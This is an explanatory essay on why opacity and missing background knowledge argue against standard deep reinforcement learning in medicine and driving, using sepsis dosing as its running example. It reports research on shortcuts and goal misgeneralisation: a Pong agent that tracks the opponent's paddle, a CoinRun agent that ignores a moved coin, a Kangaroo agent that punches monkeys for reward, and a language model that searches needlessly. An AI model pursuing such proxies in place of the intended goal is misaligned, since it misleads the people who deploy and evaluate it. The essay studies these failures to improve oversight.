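# Why interpretability and background knowledge matter for deploying reinforcement learning in safety-critical domains

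## What is the argument against using deep reinforcement learning where mistakes cause harm?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by collecting numerical rewards. In deep RL, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. The method became widely known through programs that play Atari games and Go, and researchers have since tried it on robots, financial trading and patient records. Many of these researchers argue that deep RL, at least in its standard form, should not be used in hospitals, on roads or anywhere else where a wrong decision injures someone. Their reasons are that people cannot read what the network has learned and that the agent starts without the knowledge people already have.

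### How an agent learns to choose a dose

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors in intensive care treat the falling blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, and keep adjusting both. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) turn this into an RL problem using past patients' records and compare several time-step lengths. The usual length is four hours, a convention from the AI Clinician, the dosing system that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

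The *state* is the patient's condition at the start of a step. Nobody observes it directly, so the agent works from 38 recorded features, of which 33 change over time, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and five stay fixed. The *action* is a dose of fluids and vasopressors. Sun and Tang divide each into five levels, which makes 25 combinations. The top fluid level is two litres or more per four-hour step. The *reward* comes only at the end and is 100 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. A *policy* maps what the agent observes to the dose it picks.

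Training aims at the highest expected *discounted return*, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, survival is worth about 96 at the end of five steps and 100 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 83, at the end of 20 steps (80 hours, the longest record in the data).

The network in this example does not output a dose. It outputs a *Q-value* for each of the 25 doses, meaning the total future reward to expect from giving that dose now and following the policy afterwards, and the policy takes the highest permitted number. The textbook rule for learning these values, Q-learning, is

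Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for some dose stands at 60, no reward arrives during the step, and the best Q-value four hours later is 70. With α at 0.1 the estimate moves to 60 + 0.1 × (69.3 − 60) = 60.93. Over many such corrections the reward for survival spreads backwards to the doses that preceded it. Deep RL swaps the table of Q-values for a network and adjusts the network's weights towards the same target.

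An agent that plays a video game can learn by trying moves and seeing what happens. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) calls this online RL and contrasts it with offline RL, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Sepsis dosing has to be offline, because doctors may not give patients arbitrary doses to test their effects. This creates a problem called distributional shift. The network produces a Q-value for every dose, including doses that doctors almost never gave in that situation, and nothing in the data corrects those values when they are too high. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the method, describes early remedies that either keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or estimate how uncertain the network is away from it. Sun and Tang take the first approach, excluding any dose whose estimated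 probability under the doctors' own behaviour falls below a threshold. Because this filter is based on how common a dose is, not how safe it is, it can allow a harmful dose and exclude the right one.

### Reading a policy and explaining it afterwards

Anyone with a neural network's file can print every weight, but a single weight has no meaning that a doctor could agree or disagree with. Even a modest layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs has 4,096 weights, and the Q-value of any dose for any patient depends on most of them at once.

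With enough work, researchers can still partly interpret some deep reinforcement learning agents. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes, small classifiers that look for a chosen concept in the network's internal activity, to follow how plans formed. They then altered the plans to check that the agent's moves changed too. The agent's planning procedure resembles a search that runs forwards and backwards at the same time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes further with the same network design and substantially reverse-engineers how it represents and builds its plans. But Sokoban has known rules and a small board, and the researchers had a good idea in advance of what a plan would look like. In sepsis, there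 is no agreed list of the concepts a good dosing policy should contain.

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *interpretability* from *explainability*, two terms that many authors use interchangeably. In the survey's usage, a model is interpretable if a person can follow it as it stands, while explainability involves applying a separate method to the model, usually after training. For example, a short decision tree that picks doses is interpretable, whereas a heat map of the laboratory values that most affected a network's choice is a post-hoc explanation and may be a poor account of what the network computed.

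Glanois and colleagues then borrow two tests of interpretability from earlier work. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through its calculations unaided, and *decomposable* if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations makes intuitive sense. No type of model automatically passes or fails. A very deep decision tree is not simulatable, while a network with a handful of hidden nodes may be, and a simple linear formula over heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable. They recommend applying the tests to each part separately, which is useful in the sepsis example. The reward is simulatable at a glance, but the policy is a three-layer network that nobody could work through at the bedside. The policy is not decomposable either, because its input is a learned vector that Sun and Tang produce by compressing the patient's history with a second neural network, rather than the 38 clinical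 features themselves. A doctor would learn nothing even from a perfectly readable rule over that vector.

A readable imitation of an opaque policy can count as interpretability or only as an explanation, depending on how it is used. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Among those that produce a readable policy, it counts 54 that learn or build one directly and 34 that train a readable imitation of an opaque one. If a hospital runs the imitation, people can read the policy that chooses the doses. But if it runs the original network and keeps the imitation for reference, they are reading an explanation, which can be wrong wherever it disagrees with the network.

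### What people know before training starts

The other complaint concerns background knowledge, which comes in more forms than "rules". *Informed Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes eight, and each has a plausible counterpart in sepsis care:

- algebraic equations, such as the formula for mean arterial pressure from the two readings on a cuff
- logic rules, such as "if shock persists after fluids, start a vasopressor"
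- simulation results, for instance from a computer model of the circulation
- differential equations, such as those for how fast a drug leaves the blood
- knowledge graphs, such as a database of drugs that interact
- probabilistic relations, such as how often a given laboratory value accompanies shock
- invariances, such as the fact that the right dose is the same whether the chart gives weight in pounds or kilograms
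- human feedback, such as a consultant's rejection of a proposed dose.

The knowledge most directly useful to an agent is about which actions are legal in a situation, what they achieve, and what patterns of behaviour follow. *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (2026) calls this behavioural knowledge. Standard sepsis care includes this kind of knowledge. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors traditionally aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and add vasopressors if shock continues. The article adds that a single pressure target now looks inappropriate and that the balance between fluids and vasopressors remains in dispute. Background knowledge can be out of date, and an agent given it as fixed truth will inherit the error.

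The standard agent also uses human knowledge. Sun and Tang chose the 38 features, set the dose levels at clinically relevant boundaries and tied the policy to what doctors tend to do. But this knowledge is not stated explicitly in the agent. No line in the system contains the guideline, so nobody can check that the policy respects it or change it when the guideline changes.

### The argument in premises

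Authors usually state the argument in a sentence or two. Written out, with the steps they tend to leave implicit, it looks like this:

1. Where a wrong decision can seriously harm someone, people should put a policy to use only if they can check it beforehand, keep it from actions they know to be dangerous, and give reasons for what it does.
2. A deep RL policy is a neural network, and people cannot read such a network well enough to check it or to draw reasons from it.
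3. Neither testing nor post-hoc explanation makes up for this.
4. The most dangerous situations are often rare, records of them are scarce, and nobody may produce more by experimenting on patients or road users.
5. An agent that learns from reward alone therefore fails to acquire much of what people already know about those situations, including which actions to avoid.
6. So people should not use deep RL in its standard form where mistakes cause serious harm.

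The argument depends heavily on its third premise, which is rarely defended. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands because trials showed that they work, and a sceptic can ask why a dosing policy should face a stricter rule. The conclusion applies only to deep RL "in its standard form", and most people who make the argument are proposing a modified form.

The complaint about background knowledge is older than the one about opacity. *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Dzeroski et al., 2001) used the blocks world, a toy domain in which an agent stacks blocks. It described states through relations among objects, such as on(a, b), so that the agent could abstract away from specific goals and reuse earlier learning in harder situations. The problem it addressed was how to represent states. Early relational systems were purely symbolic, and opacity became a pressing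 concern only after deep networks took over.

Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) argued in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* that deep RL needs very large datasets, cannot reason at an abstract level, and is too opaque for uses where verifiability matters. To address all three problems, they proposed a system in which a neural network turns raw images into symbols for objects and a symbolic component learns how to act on them. They also built common-sense assumptions into the system, such as that objects persist over time and that nearby objects matter more than distant ones.

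They compared their prototype with DQN, a standard deep RL method that learns Q-values directly from pixels. In the small game they used, the agent moves around a screen, gaining a point for each cross it touches and losing one for each circle. When the objects were in the same grid every time, DQN did much better. After a few hundred rounds of training, it collected only crosses, compared with about 70% crosses for the prototype. When the objects appeared at random, DQN was still at chance, around 50%, after 1,000 rounds, while the prototype reached about 70%. The gap was similar when both were trained on the grid and then tested on random layouts.

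This is decent evidence that built-in assumptions help when situations vary and training is short, but weak evidence for any broader claim. The game has only three shapes, the assumptions fit it closely, and the comparison doesn't count the prototype's earlier training of its image network on 5,000 pictures, equal to 50 rounds. On opacity, Garnelo and colleagues point out that one can trace each move to the Q-values of particular object pairs, but they did not test whether people could use that to catch a mistake.

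Later versions of the argument combine the same complaints but emphasise one more than the others. Glanois and colleagues judge deep RL "not mature enough" for driving and medicine and want policies that people can inspect before deployment. Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, use learned logical rules to address both the unreadability of learned policies and deep RL's difficulty coping when the number of objects changes. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, attribute slow learning, poor generalisation, and the lack of safety and interpretability to the neglect of knowledge about facts, relations and rules. Cheng and colleagues (2025) see opacity as the obstacle in healthcare, driving and finance, and the remedies they review are mostly explanations. These works state the complaint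 in their opening pages to justify the methods that follow, so they are good evidence that the field believes it but much weaker evidence that it is true.

### Why the two complaints come apart

Symbols are meant to fix both defects, but the defects are separate, since a policy can be readable and still wrong. For example, a one-line policy might give two litres of fluid whenever mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg. Any nurse can read that rule, and it could kill a patient whose heart is already failing. Readability gives someone the chance to notice this before the policy reaches a ward, but it doesn't make the rule correct. An agent trained on bad data can learn a bad readable rule as easily as a bad unreadable one.

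Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe shields, which are components that block risky actions while the agent runs. An engineer supplies a model of the environment and a statement of what must not happen, and an algorithm works out which actions are too risky in each state. For example, when a delivery drone flies close to a building in wind, the shield can stop it from flying north because a gust might carry it into the wall. The policy can be any network, since the safety requirement is independent of the learning objective. However, the guarantee is only as good as the model, so the shield doesn't protect against hazards the model leaves out.

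A shield may not be readable either. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) notes that shields are typically large lookup tables that list the allowed actions for each state without explaining why an action is missing. A doctor working with such a system would have a network and a shield that nobody can read, but would still have some protection against the dangers its designers wrote down.

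### Four needs

Since one defect can be mended while the other stays, a remedy has to answer to something more specific than "trustworthy". Glanois and colleagues sort the reasons for wanting intelligible policies into ethical, legal, operational and usability concerns. Adding the complaint about knowledge gives four practical needs:

1. Inspecting the policy before use. Someone responsible, at the hospital or the regulator, can examine the policy and find out whether its choices rest on medically sensible relations or on accidents of the data.
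2. Ruling out known dangerous actions. If doctors already know that a dose is unacceptable for a certain patient, the system never gives it, whatever its Q-value.
3. Giving reasons to the person who acts on a decision or is affected by it. The doctor at the bedside has minutes to accept or refuse a dose, and the patient's family may ask about it later.
4. Coping with scarce data and rare situations. The policy behaves sensibly for the patient whose combination of illnesses hardly appears in the records.

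A method can meet one of these needs and fail another. An engineer with a week may be able to inspect a set of 300 rules that is useless to a doctor with five minutes, and Glanois and colleagues stress that what counts as intelligible differs between end-users, designers and legislators. The needs also require different kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof can establish that a system never takes a forbidden action within a given model of the world, but only a study with people can establish that an explanation helped somebody decide.

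## What can go wrong unnoticed in a policy nobody can read?

A deep RL agent can earn an excellent score by relying on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about. Such a policy may work well until the feature stops predicting success at the task, so finding shortcuts is a large part of inspecting a policy before use. The clearest evidence of shortcuts comes from video games, where researchers can change one thing at a time and watch what the agent does.

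### How a high score hides a shortcut

Suppose two things move together in every training episode, such as a ball and a paddle that follows it. A policy that reacts to the paddle makes the same moves and collects the same reward as one that reacts to the ball. Training corrects the network only through reward, so it doesn't correct this reliance on the paddle, and the network tends to settle on whichever is easier to learn. Testing on new episodes of the same game doesn't reveal the fault, because the paddle follows the ball there too. The fault appears only when something separates the two, and by then the policy may be in use.

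A shortcut can survive training even if it sometimes conflicts with the intended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out how rare these conflicts must be. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and following the shortcut lowers the return in a share α of training situations, then a policy that always follows the shortcut falls at most α short of the best possible average return. In practice, training stops at a policy within some small margin ε of that best return. If α ≤ ε, the shortcut policy is within the margin, and training can end with it.

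Let β be the share of such situations after deployment, and suppose the shortcut loses more than C in each. The policy then loses more than βC after deployment. With α at 0.001, β at 0.9 and C at 0.5, a policy that lost at most 0.001 in training loses more than 0.45 after deployment. The theorem shows that training can end this way, but not how often it does.

### The Pong agent that watched the wrong paddle

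In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found a previously unreported shortcut in this game, although Pong is among the oldest tests in deep RL (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024).

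They found it because they had built agents that people can read. The agents use a *concept bottleneck*, a design that forces every decision through a layer of quantities with human names. The first stage turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position and size. The second computes relations between the objects, such as distance and speed, from a fixed list of functions. The third picks the move from those relations. The researchers first trained the third stage as a small neural network with PPO, a standard algorithm, and then distilled it into a decision tree. Anyone can trace a move in the tree back to a few comparisons, such as whether a skier is more than 15 pixels from a flag.

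The readable agent averaged 17.2 on Pong, against 16.4 for an ordinary deep network trained with PPO and 14.6 for a human player. But its tree compared the height of its own paddle with the height of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. The researchers found that this worked because the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames, the correlation between the height of the ball and that of the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle easier to rely on.

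The tree came from the readable agent, so it gave the researchers only a reason to suspect the ordinary network. Heat maps of what influenced that network looked reassuring because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, both agents dropped to the level of random play, which scores −20.7 in the normal game.

Hiding the opponent is a slightly unfair test, because a missing object might upset a network that was not tracking it. A better test keeps everything on the screen but stops the opponent from moving once it has returned the ball. Its paddle then no longer gives away where the ball is, and it is also easier to beat. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, give the scores of three standard algorithms:

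| Algorithm | Normal Pong | Opponent stops after its shot |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

An engineer who chose by the normal score would have picked DQN and rejected IMPALA, the only one of the three that still wins. IMPALA's small drop also suggests the shortcut can be avoided.

Once the 2024 team knew the fault, they fixed it easily by deleting the opponent from the list of objects available to the policy. The resulting agent averaged 17.5 and could also play against an invisible opponent. The agent with the shortcut had averaged 17.2, and scores varied by nearly two points between runs, so nobody could have identified the faulty agent from the normal scores.

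Reading the trees revealed another kind of fault in Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey. The fault was in the reward, which gave more points for punching monkeys than for climbing, so the agent stayed at the bottom and punched. The readable agents averaged about 2,777 points, close to the human score of 3,035, without finishing the level. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, the agents completed it.

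### When the game gets easier

The 2025 study extended the Pong test to a range of Atari games. The researchers trained agents on the normal version of each game and then scored them on simplified versions without further training. Most robustness tests make a task harder, so a drop in score is hard to interpret because people do worse too. If a task gets easier and the score still drops, the agent has probably learned something other than the task.

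Agents' scores dropped sharply on simplified versions of the games, across several algorithms. In Pong, DQN lost 34 points on a 42-point scale. On the study's project page, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) give the example of agents that fail to cross a road when no cars are driving on it. About 130 people also played, and human scores went up on the simplified versions of 13 out of 15 games.

TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, a summary page from the same group, reports that agents given a list of objects instead of pixels also do badly on the simplified games. The readable Pong agent's performance had likewise collapsed when its opponent vanished. Its readability helped only because somebody read the tree and acted on what they found.

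The comparison with people is informative but somewhat unequal. A person new to Pong already knows how balls move, while the agent has seen only one version of one game. A version that looks simpler to a person may also look unfamiliar to a network. The study's title is much too broad, since these agents learned single games from scratch and the result provides little evidence about AI systems with broader training. Delfosse and colleagues caution that the findings may not transfer to realistic domains.

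### The coin that moved

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. This is more worrying than an agent that simply gets stuck, because an agent that keeps its abilities can do more damage.

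Their other experiments produced similar results. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was trained to collect keys and open chests in mazes where keys were scarce. It kept hoarding keys when there were plenty, although only opening chests earned reward.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. The maze required more variety, and the mouse kept using location until the region in which the cheese could appear was quite large.

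Getting the coin in a test where it has been moved doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was seeking it. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of altered levels, but many of the coins were along its route. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%, and the small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. The paper also reports a method that corrects the fault by letting the agent continue learning in the altered levels, without any reward information from them.

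Shortcuts also turn up in much newer agents. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a language model that could search the web or run Python code. During training, they attached an irrelevant tag to all the factual questions, which searching helps to answer, and later put the same tag on maths problems. On one set of school maths problems, the search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1% while accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so anyone who checked only the answers would have missed the extra searches. No such shortcut formed for Python, which the agent had not learned to use well, so the researchers suspect that competence with a tool makes shortcuts more likely. Penalising each tool call that a second model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the needless searches.

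### What reading the policy added

The researchers found the CoinRun fault without reading a policy. They guessed that the agent might be heading for a position rather than for the coin, and they tested this by moving the coin. The fault in Pong was much harder to guess, because it takes some imagination to suspect that an agent with a near-perfect score is ignoring the ball. Reading the tree showed the researchers what to change in the game, and the changed game confirmed the fault in the deep network, whose own workings they had not read.

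Inspecting only one part of an agent can give a wrong idea of what it will do. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues found no discernible difference between the critic's estimates with and without a coin in view. The estimates were highest at the wall that ends the level, so someone who inspected only the critic might have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall. However, the researchers also made the wall passable, and on all 114 occasions when the agent reached it, the agent continued right, through the wall.

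Delfosse and colleagues argue that only altered environments can expose a black-box agent's shortcuts. The claim seems too strong, since researchers have learned a lot about planning inside the Sokoban agents, but it fairly describes ordinary practice.

The main weakness of altered environments is that someone has to think of the alteration. Abdel Sadek and colleagues try to automate that step. They define an agent's *regret* in a situation as the return the best policy would get there minus the return the agent gets. A second program, the adversary, looks for situations with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse runs to the corner instead of the cheese, its regret is high whenever the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary moves the cheese even if nobody suspected the shortcut.

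In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns a return within ε of the best possible on any mix of situations the adversary can reach. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind resisted the fault better than standard training, but they sometimes failed. The approach requires a simulator and a reward that is correct even in unusual situations. The adversary can also vary only what the designers made variable, so it could not have exposed the mouse's fault if they had fixed the cheese in the corner.

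So the argument's third premise, that testing cannot make up for an unreadable policy, is true only of tests run under the training conditions. Tests under altered conditions can make up for it, but only for the conditions they cover, and a readable policy makes it easier to choose which conditions to change.

### From games to hospitals and roads

The game results show that a policy can beat human players while relying on the wrong signal, but they don't show how common this is in medicine or driving. Pong has three moving objects and an opponent that follows a fixed rule, so a near-perfect stand-in for the ball is unusually likely. A patient's record has far more features, and most are much more loosely related.

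Hospital records, however, have their own stand-ins. A repeated blood test may reflect a doctor's worry as much as the patient's condition. A dosing policy that relied on the number of tests could do well on past records, then go wrong when the hospital started testing everyone on a schedule. This example is hypothetical, but the mechanism is the same as in Pong.

Nobody can rerun a patient's illness with one thing changed. Researchers can edit a record and see whether the recommended dose changes, which reveals what the policy relies on, but they can't score the new dose because they have no outcome for the edited patient. This makes reading the policy more valuable in a hospital than in a game, and also harder. The Pong agents got their objects directly from the game's memory, and their designers could list the relations that mattered, though even within Atari that list could not describe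 the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. Sun and Tang's sepsis policy uses a compressed input and has no such list.

Driving is closer to the games, because engineers can change a scene in a simulator or on a closed track. They can remove the car ahead to test whether a policy brakes for the red light or only copies that car. Driving on ordinary roads is a weaker test, because the car ahead usually stops at red lights too.

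## What does an agent lose by learning without background knowledge?

Inspecting a policy can reveal that an agent relies on the wrong signal, as in Pong, but it can't supply the knowledge the agent lacks. A network that starts from random weights has to learn from rewards alone what a nurse learns in the first week on a ward. This takes a great many trials, some of them harmful, and what the network learns may stop working when the number or arrangement of objects changes. The strength of this objection to deep RL in 2026 depends on how many agents still start from random weights.

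### Many trials for ordinary tasks, far more for rare events

Deep RL usually needs millions of interactions even for relatively simple problems, according to Yu and colleagues. One reason is that reward often comes only after a long run of correct actions. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) used a grid game called DoorKey, in which the agent must pick up the key that matches a door, unlock the door and walk to a goal square. The agent earns between 0.1 and 1 point for finishing, depending on speed, and 0 if it doesn't finish. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so it learns nothing useful about keys until it happens to complete the whole sequence. The training runs lasted 3 to 10 million steps.

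A person would only need to be told to take the key that matches the door. Veronese and colleagues gave DQN three rules of this kind, which another team's program had learned on a tiny map with one key. On a somewhat larger map with one key, the rules made little difference. With two or four keys, the agent with rules earned more than twice the average return of plain DQN. On the largest map with four keys, every method did badly, including theirs. In this game at least, background knowledge helped most on tasks that were hard but not hopeless to learn by trial and error.

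Rare events are a more stubborn problem, because an agent can't learn from something that has not happened yet. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in 1 in 1,000 patients with a certain condition, and 1 in 100 patients have the condition. The reaction then occurs in 1 patient in 100,000. The chance that n patients include no case at all is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires

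(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999 ≈ 299,572

or about 300,000 patients. A hospital that treats 1,000 such patients a year would need three centuries. One case also teaches very little. If the agent chose at random among the 25 sepsis doses each time a patient prone to the reaction arrived, it would need about 95 of these patients on average to try every dose once. That means roughly 9.5 million patients in total.

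Records pooled from 300 hospitals could cover 300,000 patients in a year, but they would contain only the doses that doctors chose. Doctors who know about the reaction avoid the drug, so the records contain less evidence of the dangers that doctors understand best.

The number of trials is less of an obstacle for self-driving cars, since a fleet of 1,000 cars making ten trips a day completes about 300,000 trips in a month. The difficulty is letting the agent learn the outcome of a dangerous choice. If a safety driver brakes in time, the agent never sees what its choice would have caused, and if nobody brakes, it learns from a crash.

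### Exploration that can hurt people

An agent has to try actions whose value it doesn't know in order to discover better ones. DQN normally does this by taking a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Engineers often start ε near 1 and lower it during training. Garnelo and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for their symbolic agent.

Nobody would run this procedure on a ward. With ε at 0.1, a patient treated for 20 steps would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of receiving at least one random dose. A fifth of the random doses would include the highest fluid level, regardless of the state of the patient's heart.

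Lowering ε makes harm less frequent but slows learning. An agent that learns only from reward still has no reason to rate a harmful dose poorly until bad outcomes follow it. In the sepsis example, the only bad outcome is death. A pharmacist can prevent the same mistake by putting a warning on the chart before any patient is harmed.

### When the objects change

The blocks world is a simple example of why a policy may not carry over to a new situation. *Incorporating Relational Background Knowledge into Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic* (Payani and Fekri, 2020) describes a version with three blocks, a, b and c, and a floor. The predicate on(X, Y) means that X is on Y. X and Y can each be any of the four objects, so the state is a list of 16 true-or-false values, such as those of on(a, b) and on(c, floor). Actions have the form move(X, Y), which also gives 16 combinations,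 though many are impossible.

A standard network takes the 16 values as its inputs and has one output for each move. Adding a fourth block increases the number of values to 25, and the trained network has no inputs for the extra nine. An engineer could leave spare inputs for future blocks, but training would not have given them useful weights. Even with three blocks, the network may learn to put a on b without learning anything about putting c on b, because the two moves involve different inputs and outputs. Training it on every case is also impractical because the number of arrangements grows so quickly with the number of blocks. Three blocks can form 13 arrangements of stacks, four can form 73, and ten can form 58,941,091.

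A person stacking blocks knows that to free one, you move whatever is on top of it to the floor. This rule uses variables rather than the names of particular blocks, so it works whether there are three blocks or three hundred.

An agent can fail when only the arrangement of objects changes. In the game that Garnelo and colleagues used, DQN mastered the fixed layout by learning to move diagonally down the screen, but this route was useless once the objects were placed elsewhere.

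Likewise, a driving policy that takes the positions of the five nearest vehicles has no input for a sixth, and a dosing policy has no output for a drug that the hospital started using last month. This weakness is limited to networks with fixed lists of inputs and outputs. The attention-based networks behind language models accept varying numbers of inputs and can treat them alike. A policy that used such a network and was trained to stack three blocks could take in a fourth, but it might not stack ten correctly.

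### The case for learning without human knowledge

The Go program AlphaGo Zero is hard to reconcile with the claim that background knowledge matters so much. Google DeepMind (2017) presented it as free from the limits of human knowledge. It started with random weights and learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. Before each move, it simulated 1,600 continuations, using its network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Training then adjusted the network to match the moves that the search favoured and to predict the winner.

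In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. This result doesn't isolate the effect of human knowledge, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and search. Two other comparisons isolate it better. A network of the same design, trained to imitate human experts, predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had the same general design but started from human games and used hand-made features.

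In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) sees a pattern in such results. Building in researchers' knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a general method that uses more computation does better. Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat programs built on human understanding, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the idea to future agents, which they expect to reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience.

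AlphaGo Zero's success is good evidence that human knowledge is not always necessary and can hold a system back. But its developers still gave it the exact rules of Go, the legal moves in each position, a network shaped like the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change the game. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) considers it an overstatement to say that the system learned from a blank slate.

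The game's rules matter most for the comparison with medicine because they give the agent a perfect simulator. At 1,600 simulations per move, the agent runs 320,000 during a 200-move game, more than the number of patients needed to see one rare reaction. The final score is also beyond dispute. No equivalent rules specify how a patient with sepsis will respond to a litre of fluid, and a simulator built from hospital records would be least reliable for the doses and patients that rarely appear in them.

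Losing a game of Go also harms no one. Every earlier program had a rule against filling in its own eyes, the empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Silver and colleagues left this rule out, so their program could make the mistake until it learned from lost games. It was also slow to learn ladders, a type of capture that human beginners pick up early. In a hospital, an agent learning the same way would give a drug to allergic patients until it learned from their reactions not to.

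Sutton's argument also depends on computation becoming steadily cheaper. It applies where computation can generate more experience, as in Go, or where recordings are already plentiful, as in speech recognition. But cheaper computation doesn't provide more data on patients with a rare combination of illnesses. Sutton is also writing about which methods eventually perform best, while a hospital has to consider the patients who die before a method reaches that performance.

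### Agents that start from pretrained models

Garnelo and colleagues complained in 2016 that deep RL ignores what people know. This was fair then but is now out of date for much of the field, because many developers first train a network on text, images or demonstrations before applying RL. The essay *The Second Half* notes that OpenAI used RL successfully on the video game Dota and on robotic hands but came nowhere near solving web navigation. According to the essay, the web navigation agents lacked the general knowledge that a model gains from pretraining on language, which may matter more than the RL algorithm.

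In robotics, the usual starting point is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces movements. Developers start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it on human demonstrations. Companies are developing similar models for cars.

*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) tested RL that starts from a pretrained model. The model proposes several short sequences of movement, a small second network suggests limited changes to them, and the robot carries out the candidate with the highest Q-value. Exploration therefore stays close to movements that already make some sense. On all eight tasks, which included flipping a toy egg and threading a flower into a bottle, the robot succeeded in 30 out of 30 trials after an average of 19.1 minutes of practice per task.

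On four of the tasks, Dong and colleagues also tried HIL-SERL, an RL system that learns its policy from scratch. The table gives successes out of 30.

| Task | Pretrained, no RL | RL from scratch | RL from scratch, more practice | Pretrained, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg flip | 16 | 13 | not tested | 30 |
| Cube pick | 22 | 0 | 27 | 30 |
| Pool shot | 23 | 1 | 13 | 30 |
| Flower insertion | 14 | 8 | not tested | 30 |

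Pretraining explains only part of the gap between HIL-SERL, which learned from scratch, and EXPO-FT, because the two also use different algorithms. People also helped EXPO-FT by demonstrating tasks when the pretrained model was too weak at them and by correcting the robot during training. HIL-SERL had done very well in its developers' own tests, where objects started in a narrower range of positions, and with more practice it nearly matched EXPO-FT at picking up the cube. Still, the pretrained model gave EXPO-FT a large head start, succeeding in well over half the trials before any RL.

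A second method had similar results. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains a small network to refine its movements, penalizing large departures from them. On a difficult screw-insertion task, success rose from 20% to 65%. Across four tasks, the hardest steps became up to three times faster after minutes to a few hours of practice.

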